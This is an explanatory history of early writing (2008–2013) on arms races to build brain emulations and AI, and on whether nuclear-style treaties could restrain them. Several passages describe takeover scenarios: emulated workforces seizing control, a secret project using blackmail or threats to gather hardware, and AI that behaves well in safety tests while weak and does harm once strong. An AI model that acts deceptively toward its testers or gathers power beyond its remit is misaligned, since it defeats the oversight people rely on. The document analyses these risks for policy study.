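# Early proposals for avoiding arms races and coordinating the development of brain emulation

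## What brain emulation is and why a race to build it was feared

Whole brain emulation, which science fiction usually calls "uploading", is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. The builders would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model on a computer. If the copy were faithful enough, it would behave as the original person would, with the same memories, skills and, presumably, habits.

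Between 2009 and 2013 a handful of researchers asked whether states and companies would race to develop brain emulation if it became possible, since each might expect to gain enormously by getting it first. They also asked whether racing would make the developers careless and whether any agreement could restrain them. Most of these researchers worked at the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small non-profit in California concerned with the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at Oxford University that studied threats to human survival and other questions about the very long-term future.

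### Scanning, modelling, running

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to a two-day workshop. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) then drew up a technical roadmap of more than a hundred pages, *Whole Brain Emulation*. The workshop avoided social and economic consequences, including the question of who would build an emulation first, and later writing on races took up that question.

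An emulation, in the roadmap's vocabulary, is more than a simulation. A simulation reproduces some of a system's outward results. An emulation reproduces the chain of causes inside it, at some chosen level of detail, and gets the behaviour from that. The attraction is that the builders need not know how a brain produces intelligence. They need an inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part acts on its neighbours, much as a careful clerk can copy out a book in a language he cannot read. (The comparison flatters the method a little. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that one needs a fair amount of neuroscience merely to know which details to record.)

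Brain emulation assumes that detail below some level doesn't need to be simulated. For example, a simple rule for the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, might replace the chemistry inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation", and they accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists above the smallest scales.

If that assumption holds, emulating a brain would take three steps. First, technicians would have to scan it. With anything like the microscopes of 2008, they would have to preserve the brain, slice it and image the slices, which would destroy it. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought the model would have to include individual neurons and their electrical behaviour, and perhaps their chemistry too. They put the necessary resolution at about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Second, software would have to trace every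 neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses, identify the cell types and estimate how strongly each connection acts. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, biologists in 2008 still lacked detailed electrical measurements of the cells, though they had mapped its wiring by 1986. Third, a computer would have to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings or a link to a robot.

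Sandberg and Bostrom could estimate dates only for the computing power that brain emulation would require. They extrapolated two price trends, one for supercomputers and a slower one for ordinary computers, to estimate when a million dollars would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time.

| What the model must include | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary-computer trend |
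|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

From these figures they drew what they called a rough conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical detail is enough. With a budget of a million dollars, this holds only on the faster trend. They calculated that a billion-dollar project could arrive about 11 years sooner on the faster trend or 19 on the slower, which moves the slower trend's date to 2049. The dates assume that computing keeps getting cheaper at the past rate, and they don't account for when the scanning or the neuroscience will be ready. The estimate dates from 2008 and appeared in a document they called a first draft. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, hosts a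 group that aims to replace it with a substantially revised version. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) repeated the estimate cautiously, writing that emulation "might be feasible by mid-century", but left out the condition that electrical detail is enough.

### Copies, speed and saved states

A single emulated engineer who thought at human speed would change very little. Emulation matters because an emulated person is also a file, which its owner could copy many times and, on fast enough hardware, run faster than a living brain.

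Raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years, but an emulated engineer can be copied as quickly as other software. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon put this first among her reasons for expecting rapid change. She added that an emulation, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware when someone builds it. Suppose a defence ministry emulates one good weapons engineer and owns enough hardware to run 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed. In one calendar year, each copy lives through a century of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it), and the ministry gets 100,000 engineer-years of work. If a rival reaches the same point six months later, the ministry's lead time is six calendar months, but the rival's engineers start fifty subjective years behind.

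This calculation exaggerates the advantage, because work in a wind tunnel or a foundry would take just as long however fast the engineer thought. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that early emulations would probably run more slowly than a brain if computing power was the scarce resource.

Saved states could also make emulations more productive. People work unevenly because they tire, get bored, lose focus and sleep. Shulman suggested storing an emulation at its most productive moment, starting a fresh copy from that file for each short job, and deleting the copy afterward. He guessed that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. An army could test one officer exhaustively and then start every copy from the file that passed, with the same training and the same loyalties, and it could replace casualties from storage. The copies might not accept this treatment,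 but Shulman described "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the group's aims.

### Other routes to the same place

Emulation was one of several ways people expected machines to match human ability. De novo AI, which includes the language models of the 2020s, is machine intelligence that its makers design or train from scratch, without copying a brain. Neuromorphic AI borrows mechanisms from the brain, such as a learning rule from the cortex, but doesn't copy any individual's brain. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2011), in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, instead separated "transparent" AI, whose programmers largely understand it, from "opaque" AI, whose programmers do not, and allowed for hybrids of either with emulation.

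The boundary between emulation and neuromorphic AI causes the most trouble in practice, because both draw on the same research. Salamon listed the main inputs to emulation as hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and noted that all three also speed up "brain-like AI". Funding better brain scans in the hope of copying a person faithfully may therefore produce an unfamiliar, brain-like AI first.

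Even faithful copies of human brains might lead to machines unlike humans. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in ability as each generation builds a more capable successor. Emulations could start this process. Salamon argued that if human researchers can design an AI, simulated human researchers can design it faster, so a world with emulations would not stay the same for long. For this reason, early writers on the subject seldom treated the two technologies separately. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discussed software as capable as skilled humans, whether written from scratch or copied from a brain. He reported a worry that the change would come too fast for people to deliberate about or supervise. A later analysis, Forethought's *three types of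 intelligence explosion*, sorts the possibilities by what machines would have to improve: software alone, chip technology as well, or chip production too. The first would need no new factories and so would give the least warning.

How sudden the change would be depends heavily on which requirement is met last. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that if computing power were the last to mature, increasingly complex animal emulations would appear first, giving society time to get used to the idea. If the last problem to be solved were interpreting scans or modelling neurons, the hardware would already be available, and a fairly small project could move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people.

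A hardware surplus, or "hardware overhang", is computing power already in place when the software arrives. On the faster of the roadmap's trends, a dollar bought ten times as much processing every 3.7 years. Suppose a million dollars buys enough to run one emulation in real time, but the neuroscience takes another eleven years. By then the same million would buy a thousand times as much. The first team to succeed could run a thousand copies on its first day, or fewer copies at higher speed, and a government with a billion dollars of machines could run a million.

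### Why rivals would take too little care

In this literature, a race is a competition in which each party gains by finishing first and so has reason to cut safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) wrote *Racing to the Precipice* about AI but meant their analysis to cover any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever develops it first.

Shulman thought that most attempts to improve an emulation by altering its software would leave it impaired or mentally ill. He and others feared that competition could still force developers to adopt risky changes that raised output, even if those changes altered what the emulations valued. They also feared that a group of copies with bad aims could take control of far more than its own hardware, or that emulated researchers, working in a hurry, could build an AI that nobody could control.

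A state may have reason to take dangerous shortcuts even though a disaster would hurt it along with everyone else. In an invented example, four states are competing. Winning is worth 100 to the winner, and each of the four would lose 100 in a disaster. One state can skip a round of tests, which raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points and the chance of disaster by five. Its expected gain is 10 and its expected loss is 5, so it skips the tests. But all four states face that expected loss of 5, which is 20 in total, and the group gains nothing in return, because the first state's extra chance of winning reduces the chances of the other three by the same amount. The others have the same incentive, and if all four skip the tests, their advantages cancel out and the extra danger remains.

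A state that is careful on its own still faces the risks its rivals take, and it is less likely to win the race. The incentive to take risks is strongest when the race is winner-take-all, meaning that a small lead yields lasting dominance. Shulman (2011) thought an intelligence explosion might create such a race, in which small differences in research progress could produce huge military disparities. He described rivals pursuing even very dangerous research in the hope of taking the lead.

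The states in the example would all do better with an agreement to keep the tests, provided each could check that the others were complying. Shulman expected this checking, which arms controllers call verification, to be harder for brain emulation than it had been for nuclear weapons. A more drastic remedy would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent threats to itself. A singleton would end the race, but one with bad values might be the worst outcome of all.

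### A small and informal literature

Very few people produced this work. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, wrote or co-wrote most of the papers directly about races. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, also of the Singularity Institute, worked on whether it would be better for emulation or de novo AI to come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was at Oxford, as were Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong. Peter Eckersley was from outside both institutions and had a background in computer security and digital rights. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether open research would make emulation safer.

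Much of their thinking was never published. "Almost none of the strategy work has been published," a participant wrote in the forum thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, while reporting thousands of hours of conversation between the two institutes. The work that did appear was often slight. Shulman's 2010 paper has seven pages of text, and he calls it a very brief sketch at the end. Muehlhauser and Salamon posted parts of their analysis on a forum and revised them in response to comments. Salamon (2011) opened *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* with an informal poll in which most participants at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make the arrival of general AI safer. The people polled had come to the Singularity Summit, so the result is weak evidence for anything beyond that group's opinion.

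Mainstream AI researchers mostly did not share this interest in emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence and let people choose several. At conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent of respondents chose emulation, but no respondent among the hundred most-cited authors in AI did.

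Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who also held a position at the Future of Humanity Institute, had been writing since 1994 about how cheap copies of workers would affect wages and growth. In 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued on a blog about how fast the coming change would be and what form it would take, and their dispute set the agenda. The collected exchange, which includes contributions from colleagues, contains Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" and two posts on brain emulation by Shulman.

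## 2008: Would the first working emulation give its owner a decisive lead?

Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom" on 22 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Yudkowsky. "Foom" was their word for a machine intelligence rising quickly from modest ability to overwhelming power. Hanson chose emulation because it was the kind of machine intelligence he understood best, and he wanted to show that it could transform the economy without letting anyone take over the world. Shulman disagreed in several comments and explained why the same day in his own post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008).

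### Hanson's year-long lead

Hanson wrote that the exclusive right to make emulations that cost less than human labour would be worth many trillions of dollars, so even a project with a 1 per cent chance of success might be worth a trillion to society. But he doubted that anyone could persuade an investor with a trillion dollars to fund one. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative.

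Hanson guessed that the leading project would be not much more than a year ahead. He could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so rivals would not have to retool much to copy the successful one, and news of the success would bring them enormous investment. Meanwhile, he expected the leader to quickly cut its emulation's cost by several orders of magnitude by taking shortcuts in the model and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Further savings would then be hard to find. The leader would start selling once an emulation cost well below the wages of some profession. Selling would risk leaks, but the revenue would be too tempting to refuse. Buyers and regulators would need months or years to adjust.

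Hanson based his estimate on how easily others could copy a leader's innovations. He argued that humans drew far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy what humans invented. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them, and he expected emulation firms' innovations to leak in the same way. The winning firm's shareholders might become extremely rich, and the leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. He did not see how a leader could gain more than that without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. He thought anyone who wanted to reduce the inequality should look at cultures, competing standards, marketing and regulation, which had done more than technical insight to decide who gained from computers.

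Shulman replied that copying would itself create the cartel. A project could scan a few able people with a common ideology and turn them into millions of workers who all started with the same aims. Hanson answered that profit-seeking firms would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

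### The growth relation

Shulman's post concerns the point when Hanson expected the leader to start selling. By then the project can run an emulated engineer for less than it would pay a human one. It can also run that engineer at high speed until he masters a new field, then copy him. Skilled people are no longer scarce, and the project's progress depends on how much computing hardware it has.

He described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving the emulation's design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing available to the project. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on how much the project knows. Knowledge therefore accumulates at a rate equal to hardware times efficiency:

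ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman described the relation in words, and one reader asked for equations. In the simplest case, efficiency is proportional to knowledge, so e = ks for some constant k. Knowledge then grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/(hk) years, where h is the amount of hardware. Suppose a project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years and owns 1,000 units of hardware, each of which runs one researcher. Its knowledge doubles in about seven years. With ten times the hardware, it doubles in a little over eight months.

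Shulman did not say what form e(s) would really take. He observed that steady doubling requires a very particular form, and thought that improvement would slow to a crawl with much less hardware and explode immediately with ten times as much. He was right that hardware affects how soon improvements come, but more of it cannot turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. Whatever form e(s) takes, ten times the hardware brings the project to any given level of knowledge in a tenth of the time.

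The table continues the invented example, using Hanson's guess of a one-year lead to show how much the form matters. It gives the factor by which efficiency would rise in one year.

| Units of hardware | Efficiency proportional to knowledge | Proportional to its square root | Proportional to its tenth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 1,000,000 | over 1,000 within four weeks | 51 | 1.65 |

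With a small company's hardware, a year's lead is worth little or nothing in any column. With a million units, it is worth a great deal unless returns diminish very steeply. Hanson expected the easy savings to run out early, which puts him near the last column. Shulman argued that the easy savings could not have run out when emulations first became cheaper than people, since a few thousand human researchers must have been making substantial progress to reach that point. That inference is reasonable, though a field can also slow down just after a success.

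The relation overstates what large workforces can do. It treats a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years, but real projects include steps that must be done in order. Shulman could reply that a project could use its hardware to run researchers faster instead of running more of them, though slow experiments would still delay them.

### Why a leader would gather hardware quietly

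Shulman argued that a government project could easily get hardware, because the state could give it a large share of the country's server farms. He thought many millions of copies could run at once, since each emulation would cost less than a well-paid human. A private firm would have to get its computers elsewhere. It would want as many as possible, because each software improvement is worth more to an owner with more machines to run it on, but it would also have a strong reason to hide that it was acquiring them. If it became known that a firm had cheap emulation, Shulman expected governments to take the technology under national security laws and carry out the same plan themselves, and he called it absurd to suppose that the firm could proceed without interference.

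He nevertheless worked out how it might try. Fast emulations could write books, music and computer games, and the firm could sell them online through an existing company without mentioning who had made them. The emulations would never leave the firm's own machines, so customers could not steal the software, and the firm could spend the profits on research. It could also anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person could prove itself by producing a long original text on any subject immediately on request. Shulman wrote that the project could get the use of the machines by making extravagant promises to their owner, resorting to blackmail or threats, or arguing that its aims were good.

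Shulman was describing what a determined project could do, not recommending it, but his description is a reason not to rely on the market to reveal who is ahead. He mostly disagreed with Hanson's argument about leaks, noting that companies such as Google and the investment firm Renaissance commonly kept some technical secrets for at least months. A few months might be enough for a decisive lead if the growth relation held and the hardware was available.

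Secrecy might also appeal to people with good intentions. Shulman suggested that a state with a lead and a loyal emulated population could disarm the world's dictatorships, whereas publishing the method would give every other state and group the same opportunity. Hanson had said that everyone should agree to avoid a project run by an economically powerful Stalin. Shulman answered that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run their own projects in much the same way if they feared what would happen otherwise.

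### Could a rival catch up with borrowed money?

Hanson thought the post rested on "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling emulations at a profit makes a firm rich but no better at inventing cheaper ones, and that anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would do its research with its own emulations, which it got "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson replied that using an emulation for research has an opportunity cost, which is the rent the leader could have earned on it. He added that if buying from oneself were such an advantage, firms would combine into huge conglomerates, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than the smaller firms they could be split into.

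This is sound economics for a market where emulations are for sale. Shulman was discussing the period before that, when only one project knows how to make a cost-effective emulation. Its rivals cannot rent an emulated researcher at any price, and the leader gets far more research per dollar than they do. He thought even a firm interested only in profit would wait to sell, because selling would end its monopoly and competition would then drive down its returns. A commenter pointed out that waiting is risky because a competitor may be closer than the leader thinks, and considered selling immediately the closest thing to a guarantee.

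The economist James Miller, who thought a race likely, raised a different difficulty. Suppose firm A has a cost-effective design and firm B does not. A dollar is worth more to A than to B. But if lenders expect B to make a long-term profit, B can raise all the money it wants, and A has no financial advantage. Another commenter replied that skilled people and computers are in limited supply, so A could outbid B for them. The response was that a firm able to borrow quickly and without limit would not be outbid.

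Shulman accepted Miller's argument provided that courts and property rights remained secure and a firm could approach lenders without alerting a government, but he doubted both conditions. A firm planning an intelligence explosion could promise its lenders absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, no court would be strong enough to make it pay, so the lenders would have to rely on its honour. A simpler reply is that Miller supposed B would need a lot of time as well as capital to develop its design, and lenders can supply only the capital.

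### An ordinary technology or an arms race

Hanson argued that emulation was no more winner-take-all, and no more likely to upset relations between states, than almost any technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs. He said nuclear weapons were useful only for war, whereas firms and nations would adopt emulation because it was profitable. Shulman doubted that governments would knowingly leave in private hands a technology that could put nearly everyone out of work and overturn the military balance. He thought they would be more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson replied that governments leave the development of electronics largely unregulated, and that Shulman had to show why the effects of emulation would be so much stronger.

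One reader suggested that software favours whoever is early, because customers get locked in and a firm can keep its program secret by running it only on its own servers. Hanson asked why this should be especially true of emulation. That was a fair question, but Shulman's post contains an answer. An emulated engineer, unlike a better spreadsheet, might write its own successor.

Several participants assumed that militaries would be involved. An anonymous commenter thought that economic modelling of early emulation was about as useful as economic modelling of a moon landing would have been a century earlier. The commenter was almost certain that anyone who could demonstrate a simulated brain as clever as a cat would get a vast military budget to work up to one as clever as Einstein, but offered no evidence beyond past military spending on AI and the Apollo programme. Miller expected much the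 same in "Billion Dollar Bots", posted the same day. He thought the first emulation might be slow and very expensive, but everyone would expect computing to get cheaper, so governments would start spending trillions years before emulations could dominate the economy. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would take huge chances with safety even though both would rather slow down. His only hope was an American lead so large that China would not try to win, and he doubted that this would happen.

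In his comments on Hanson's post, Shulman wrote that an unstable arms race with a winner-take-all technology in sight required either "coordinating measures such as treaties backed by inspection" or trust in the motives of the leading developer. He preferred treaties. Under his own post, he passed on a suggestion he credited to the sociologist James Hughes, that nuclear deterrence might be used to enforce a treaty on AI. He gave the idea one sentence and did not say which violations would justify the threat or who would verify them. The threat would also be hard to believe if the violation were a program hidden in a server farm.

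Hanson thought such talk was dangerous. He told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". A week later, in a post called "Total Tech Wars", he argued more carefully that people can treat any large technology as a war, and that if a substantial group believes it is in one, the others may have to act accordingly. He asked people not to create such a war by discussing it sloppily, and hoped that emulation firms would seek profits and allow themselves to depend on one another. He also warned that governments are bad at guessing which technological races they can win and overestimate the advantage of being first.

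### Which premises decide it

Hanson's warning matters only if expectations can decide the outcome. In a comment on "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky distinguished three cases. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can take everything, even when rivals share nothing. If it is steeper, a group that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull away, but sharing prevents this, and in this case expecting a war can bring one about. If progress comes in sudden jumps, one group may make a discovery that lets it take over, however much everyone shared before. Yudkowsky placed AI in the third category, while Hanson was still waiting for an argument that it belonged there.

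For emulation, the returns to further research matter most, and nobody in 2008 could measure them. The amount of hardware matters next most, because a year's lead on a few thousand machines would leave Hanson's competitive market mostly intact. Hanson admitted in "Total Tech Wars" that a group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly made the last modelling breakthrough when computers were already cheap, and that it might turn this into an overwhelming military advantage if it thought it was at war. So the two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Hanson's peaceful outcome depends a good deal on computing power being the last requirement met, or on the leader not wanting to fight.

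It also matters whether copies would obey. Shulman argued, in a further post, that Hanson could not consistently deny it. In Hanson's future, emulations live near subsistence and their owners evict them from their hardware when their training goes out of date, which means that millions of copies would submit to deletion. If owners could secure that much obedience, a state could use the same methods to build an emulated workforce and take control of the world. Hanson answered that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted death and great inequality without totalitarian rule, and that milder precautions would do, such as choosing emulations with no history of revolt or replacing old versions gradually. Shulman asked him how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could succeed by such methods. Hanson gave no figure and asked for a detailed model of how it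 would happen. Shulman said he had one, but that it would take several posts to explain. (Part of it appeared in his 2010 paper on superorganisms.)

Hanson's theory of leaks is weakest when applied to states. In June 2011, he and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street, a trading firm, how large first movers' advantages would be. A commenter in the forum thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* objected that a state may begin with a large share of the world's researchers and can keep secrets better than a firm. According to the commenter, Hanson separately argued that governments would fail to notice in time, and he regarded the Manhattan Project as a wartime anomaly. The commenter answered that a delay like the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion. The audience's votes were inconclusive, with Yudkowsky's side falling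 from 45 to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33.

Even if rivals agreed to share their work, each would have to believe that the others were sharing all of it. Yudkowsky imagined a developer with a one-day lead publishing its improvements so that everyone could keep up. The developer would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a method for running emulations ten times faster.

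## 2009 to 2013: Nuclear arms control as a guide to controlling machine intelligence

In 2008 Shulman said he preferred treaties backed by inspection to relying on the motives of whoever came first. Governments had decades of experience with such treaties, mostly on nuclear weapons, so people asking whether a treaty on machine intelligence could work tended to start with nuclear arms control. People still make this comparison. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that policy experts at a meeting made it frequently, although they stressed that the two technologies differ fundamentally.

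By 2009, several authors had called for regulation to slow research so that there would be time to make intelligent machines safe. Some believers in the "Singularity", a popular name for the upheaval such machines might cause, replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another, and a few cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman described this exchange in the abstract of his 2009 paper and said he would discuss how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. The abstract covers both emulations and AI written from scratch, but it doesn't list the differences or recommend a policy.

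In a 2011 extended abstract for an academic volume on the Singularity, Shulman and Armstrong listed three ways an AI arms race might differ from a nuclear one: a small lead might matter far more, the research itself might cause a catastrophe, and a treaty would be harder to verify and enforce. They discussed only AI, though the volume's editors counted emulation among its subjects. A reader who commented on the abstract asked whether a race between companies deserved attention too, citing IBM's involvement in Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue. Shulman and Armstrong's arguments therefore apply to emulation only by extension, and some apply better than others.

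### Months that could become generations

Shulman and Armstrong did not expect combat robots to upset the balance between the leading military powers, because a country slightly behind in drones could still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. They worried more about the speed of research. A government might launch an AI version of the Manhattan Project and gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced systems. If it then set off an intelligence explosion, a rival a few months behind could be many generations behind in weapons technology. They thought a lead of many generations was much more likely than a lead of one, which would probably not be enough, to let a state safely disarm a nuclear power.

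How far behind a rival falls depends on the speed-up as much as on the lead. At a hundred times ordinary speed, as in the earlier example of the emulated engineers, a six-month lead amounts to fifty years, the time between the navies of 1895 and the atomic bomb. At ten times, it amounts to only five years, perhaps enough to develop a better submarine. Hanson and Shulman had been unable to settle how large the speed-up would be. Shulman and Armstrong did not settle it either, but made their conclusion conditional on a large one. They left the balance between a leader's own growth and the spread of its technology for the full paper.

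To estimate the size of the lead, they looked at when the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The gaps range from three to eight years, and the first two would probably have been longer if Soviet spies had not infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had not formally taken part in it. Keeping the American monopoly after 1949 would have taken great resources and many lives. They argued that a state with a large enough lead in AI could keep its monopoly with far less of both, so states that distrusted their rivals would push research forward and make sure that their governments controlled it.

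These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because they reflect when each government decided to build a bomb as well as how quickly it could, and France and China did not start in 1945. Theft might also erase a four-year lead in software in an afternoon. Soviet physicists with American designs still needed years to produce the plutonium, but a spy who copied a finished program would need only computers to run it.

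The argument applies to emulation much as it does to AI. It depends on researchers who work very fast, as emulated engineers on fast hardware would. But if computing power were scarce when the first emulation arrived, the emulation might run more slowly than a brain, as the 2008 roadmap expected. The speed-up would then start small, and a rival six months behind would have only about six months of ordinary research to catch up on.

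### Danger before anyone uses the technology

Nuclear bombs do most of their harm when used, but Shulman and Armstrong thought that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe during its development. They found only one close parallel in the history of nuclear weapons. Manhattan Project scientists had considered whether a test might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller confirmed the result in a more formal analysis, but only in 1946, after the first explosions.

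The episode shows little about what leaders would do if a decisive weapon carried a serious risk of ending the world, because the scientists concluded that this one did not. But the project was willing to proceed on an informal calculation, which is not very reassuring.

With AI, leaders might really have to choose. Shulman and Armstrong relied on an argument by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, that more resources and better defences would help a system pursue almost any goal. Without being rebellious in any human sense, such a system might behave well in safety tests while it was weak and do great harm once it was strong. They also expected speed and safety to conflict. More computing power would let AIs run faster or in greater numbers, which would accelerate progress but make detailed human supervision impossible. To act at such speeds, the systems would need very general decision-making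 methods, which would be harder to predict and constrain. The states most optimistic or most careless about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

They nevertheless thought that developers would very probably avoid these dangers given plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort. The case for an agreement depends heavily on this, because slowing down would only postpone the disaster if nobody could ever make advanced AI safe, and there would be little need to slow down if making it safe were easy.

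Emulation shares some of these dangers. The point about supervision applies fully, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through a week every ten minutes. The point about unpredictable methods applies less, because the builders would copy the brain's general way of making decisions instead of having to invent one. A copied person might also behave well until he became powerful, as people sometimes do, but his employers could at least look at his past.

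Shulman and Armstrong gave the risk of extinction special weight because even a nuclear war that killed billions would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while AIs that killed billions probably would not. The AIs might live on without individual identities, play, love or happiness, so much of what makes life valuable would also disappear. Faithful emulations would presumably keep these things, which makes that loss less likely. The other lasting danger they named was a national monopoly that made itself permanent, perhaps as a totalitarian state. Emulation poses that danger at least as much as AI does, especially if a government can fill its army and police with copies of one loyal officer.

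### Researchers and computers instead of uranium

Nuclear inspectors can look for the rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment that a bomb requires. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, both of which are widespread. Checking compliance with an agreement would therefore require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every participating country.

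AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that the same work has peaceful and military applications. Each small advance might bring large economic and humanitarian gains, and superhuman AI much larger ones. Under a ban, governments would have to give up these gains because of a danger that was distant, new and hard to predict. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that an outright ban would need strong evidence of a very high near-term risk.

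Enforcement would also be harder. If a country breaks a nuclear agreement, others can punish it afterwards, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to withstand any punishment. Inspectors would therefore have to find the project before it succeeded. Inspectors who took a year to reach a verdict could still be useful at a uranium plant, but they might be too late to prevent an intelligence explosion.

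Emulation would be easier to police early on than later. Scanning the first brain with methods like those in the 2008 roadmap would take a large collection of microscopes, which inspectors could look for much as they look for centrifuges. Once the project had one good scan and one working model, it would no longer need the microscopes or even many human researchers, because the emulations could do the research. A treaty on emulation would therefore work best if it started early and focused on scanning. Shulman and Armstrong did not consider this difference because they were writing about AI.

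Later writers have been less pessimistic about verification. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that outsiders could probably distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from most civilian AI work. The Singularity Institute's successor has published a detailed treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). But in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

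### More to gain, but harder to agree

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable and the existing powers protect their allies, so one more nuclear state is unwelcome but not an overwhelming threat. AI endangers every state as soon as anyone develops it, either through an accident or through the actions of whoever wins the race.

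The larger gain might make up for the greater difficulty, but the higher stakes also make it more dangerous to trust a cheat. Suppose two states must choose between racing and signing an agreement, and each thinks there is an even chance that the other will cheat. In the nuclear case, let the expected harm to each state be 10 from racing and 15 from keeping an agreement while the other side cheats, because the loser still has its allies and its older weapons. An agreement without inspectors then has an expected harm of 7.5, so both should sign. In the AI case, let the harm be 20 from racing and 100 from trusting a cheat. An agreement without inspectors then has an expected harm of 50, so signing is worthwhile only if inspectors would catch more than 60 per cent of violations in time. The numbers are invented, but they show how states can have twice as much reason to avoid a race and still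 be unable to sign the simple treaty that would have been enough for nuclear weapons.

The nuclear precedent may be less encouraging than people assume. Brian Tomasik's essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, revised until 2016) quotes a 1986 assessment by Ted Greenwood, who had studied how arms control affected weapons technology. Greenwood found no agreement that had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was then able to develop, though a limit on multiple-warhead missiles had possibly held back some Soviet programmes. He later thought that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had done more, but it had restricted a use of known technology and had not prevented new technology. An agreement on AI or emulation would have to prevent new technology, which on this account nuclear agreements never did. Tomasik found some encouragement in the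 bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

Shulman and Armstrong suggested two ways forward. One was an agreement under which states would continue to develop AI in a controlled way, with stricter safety measures, and share the benefits among all the powers. Sharing reduces the reward for neglecting safety. In the earlier example of four states, a state that skipped a round of tests could expect to gain 10 and lose 5. If all four shared the winner's 100 equally whoever won, skipping the tests would bring no gain. The shares need not be equal. If the winner kept 60 and the others divided the remaining 40, the extra chance of winning would be worth about 4.7, less than the expected loss of 5.

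The winner might break its promise after it has won, and no court could stop it, just as no court could have protected the lenders in Shulman's 2008 argument. Shulman and Armstrong did not say how their agreement would handle this. The partners would be safer if they ran the project together from the start, so that none of them ever had sole possession.

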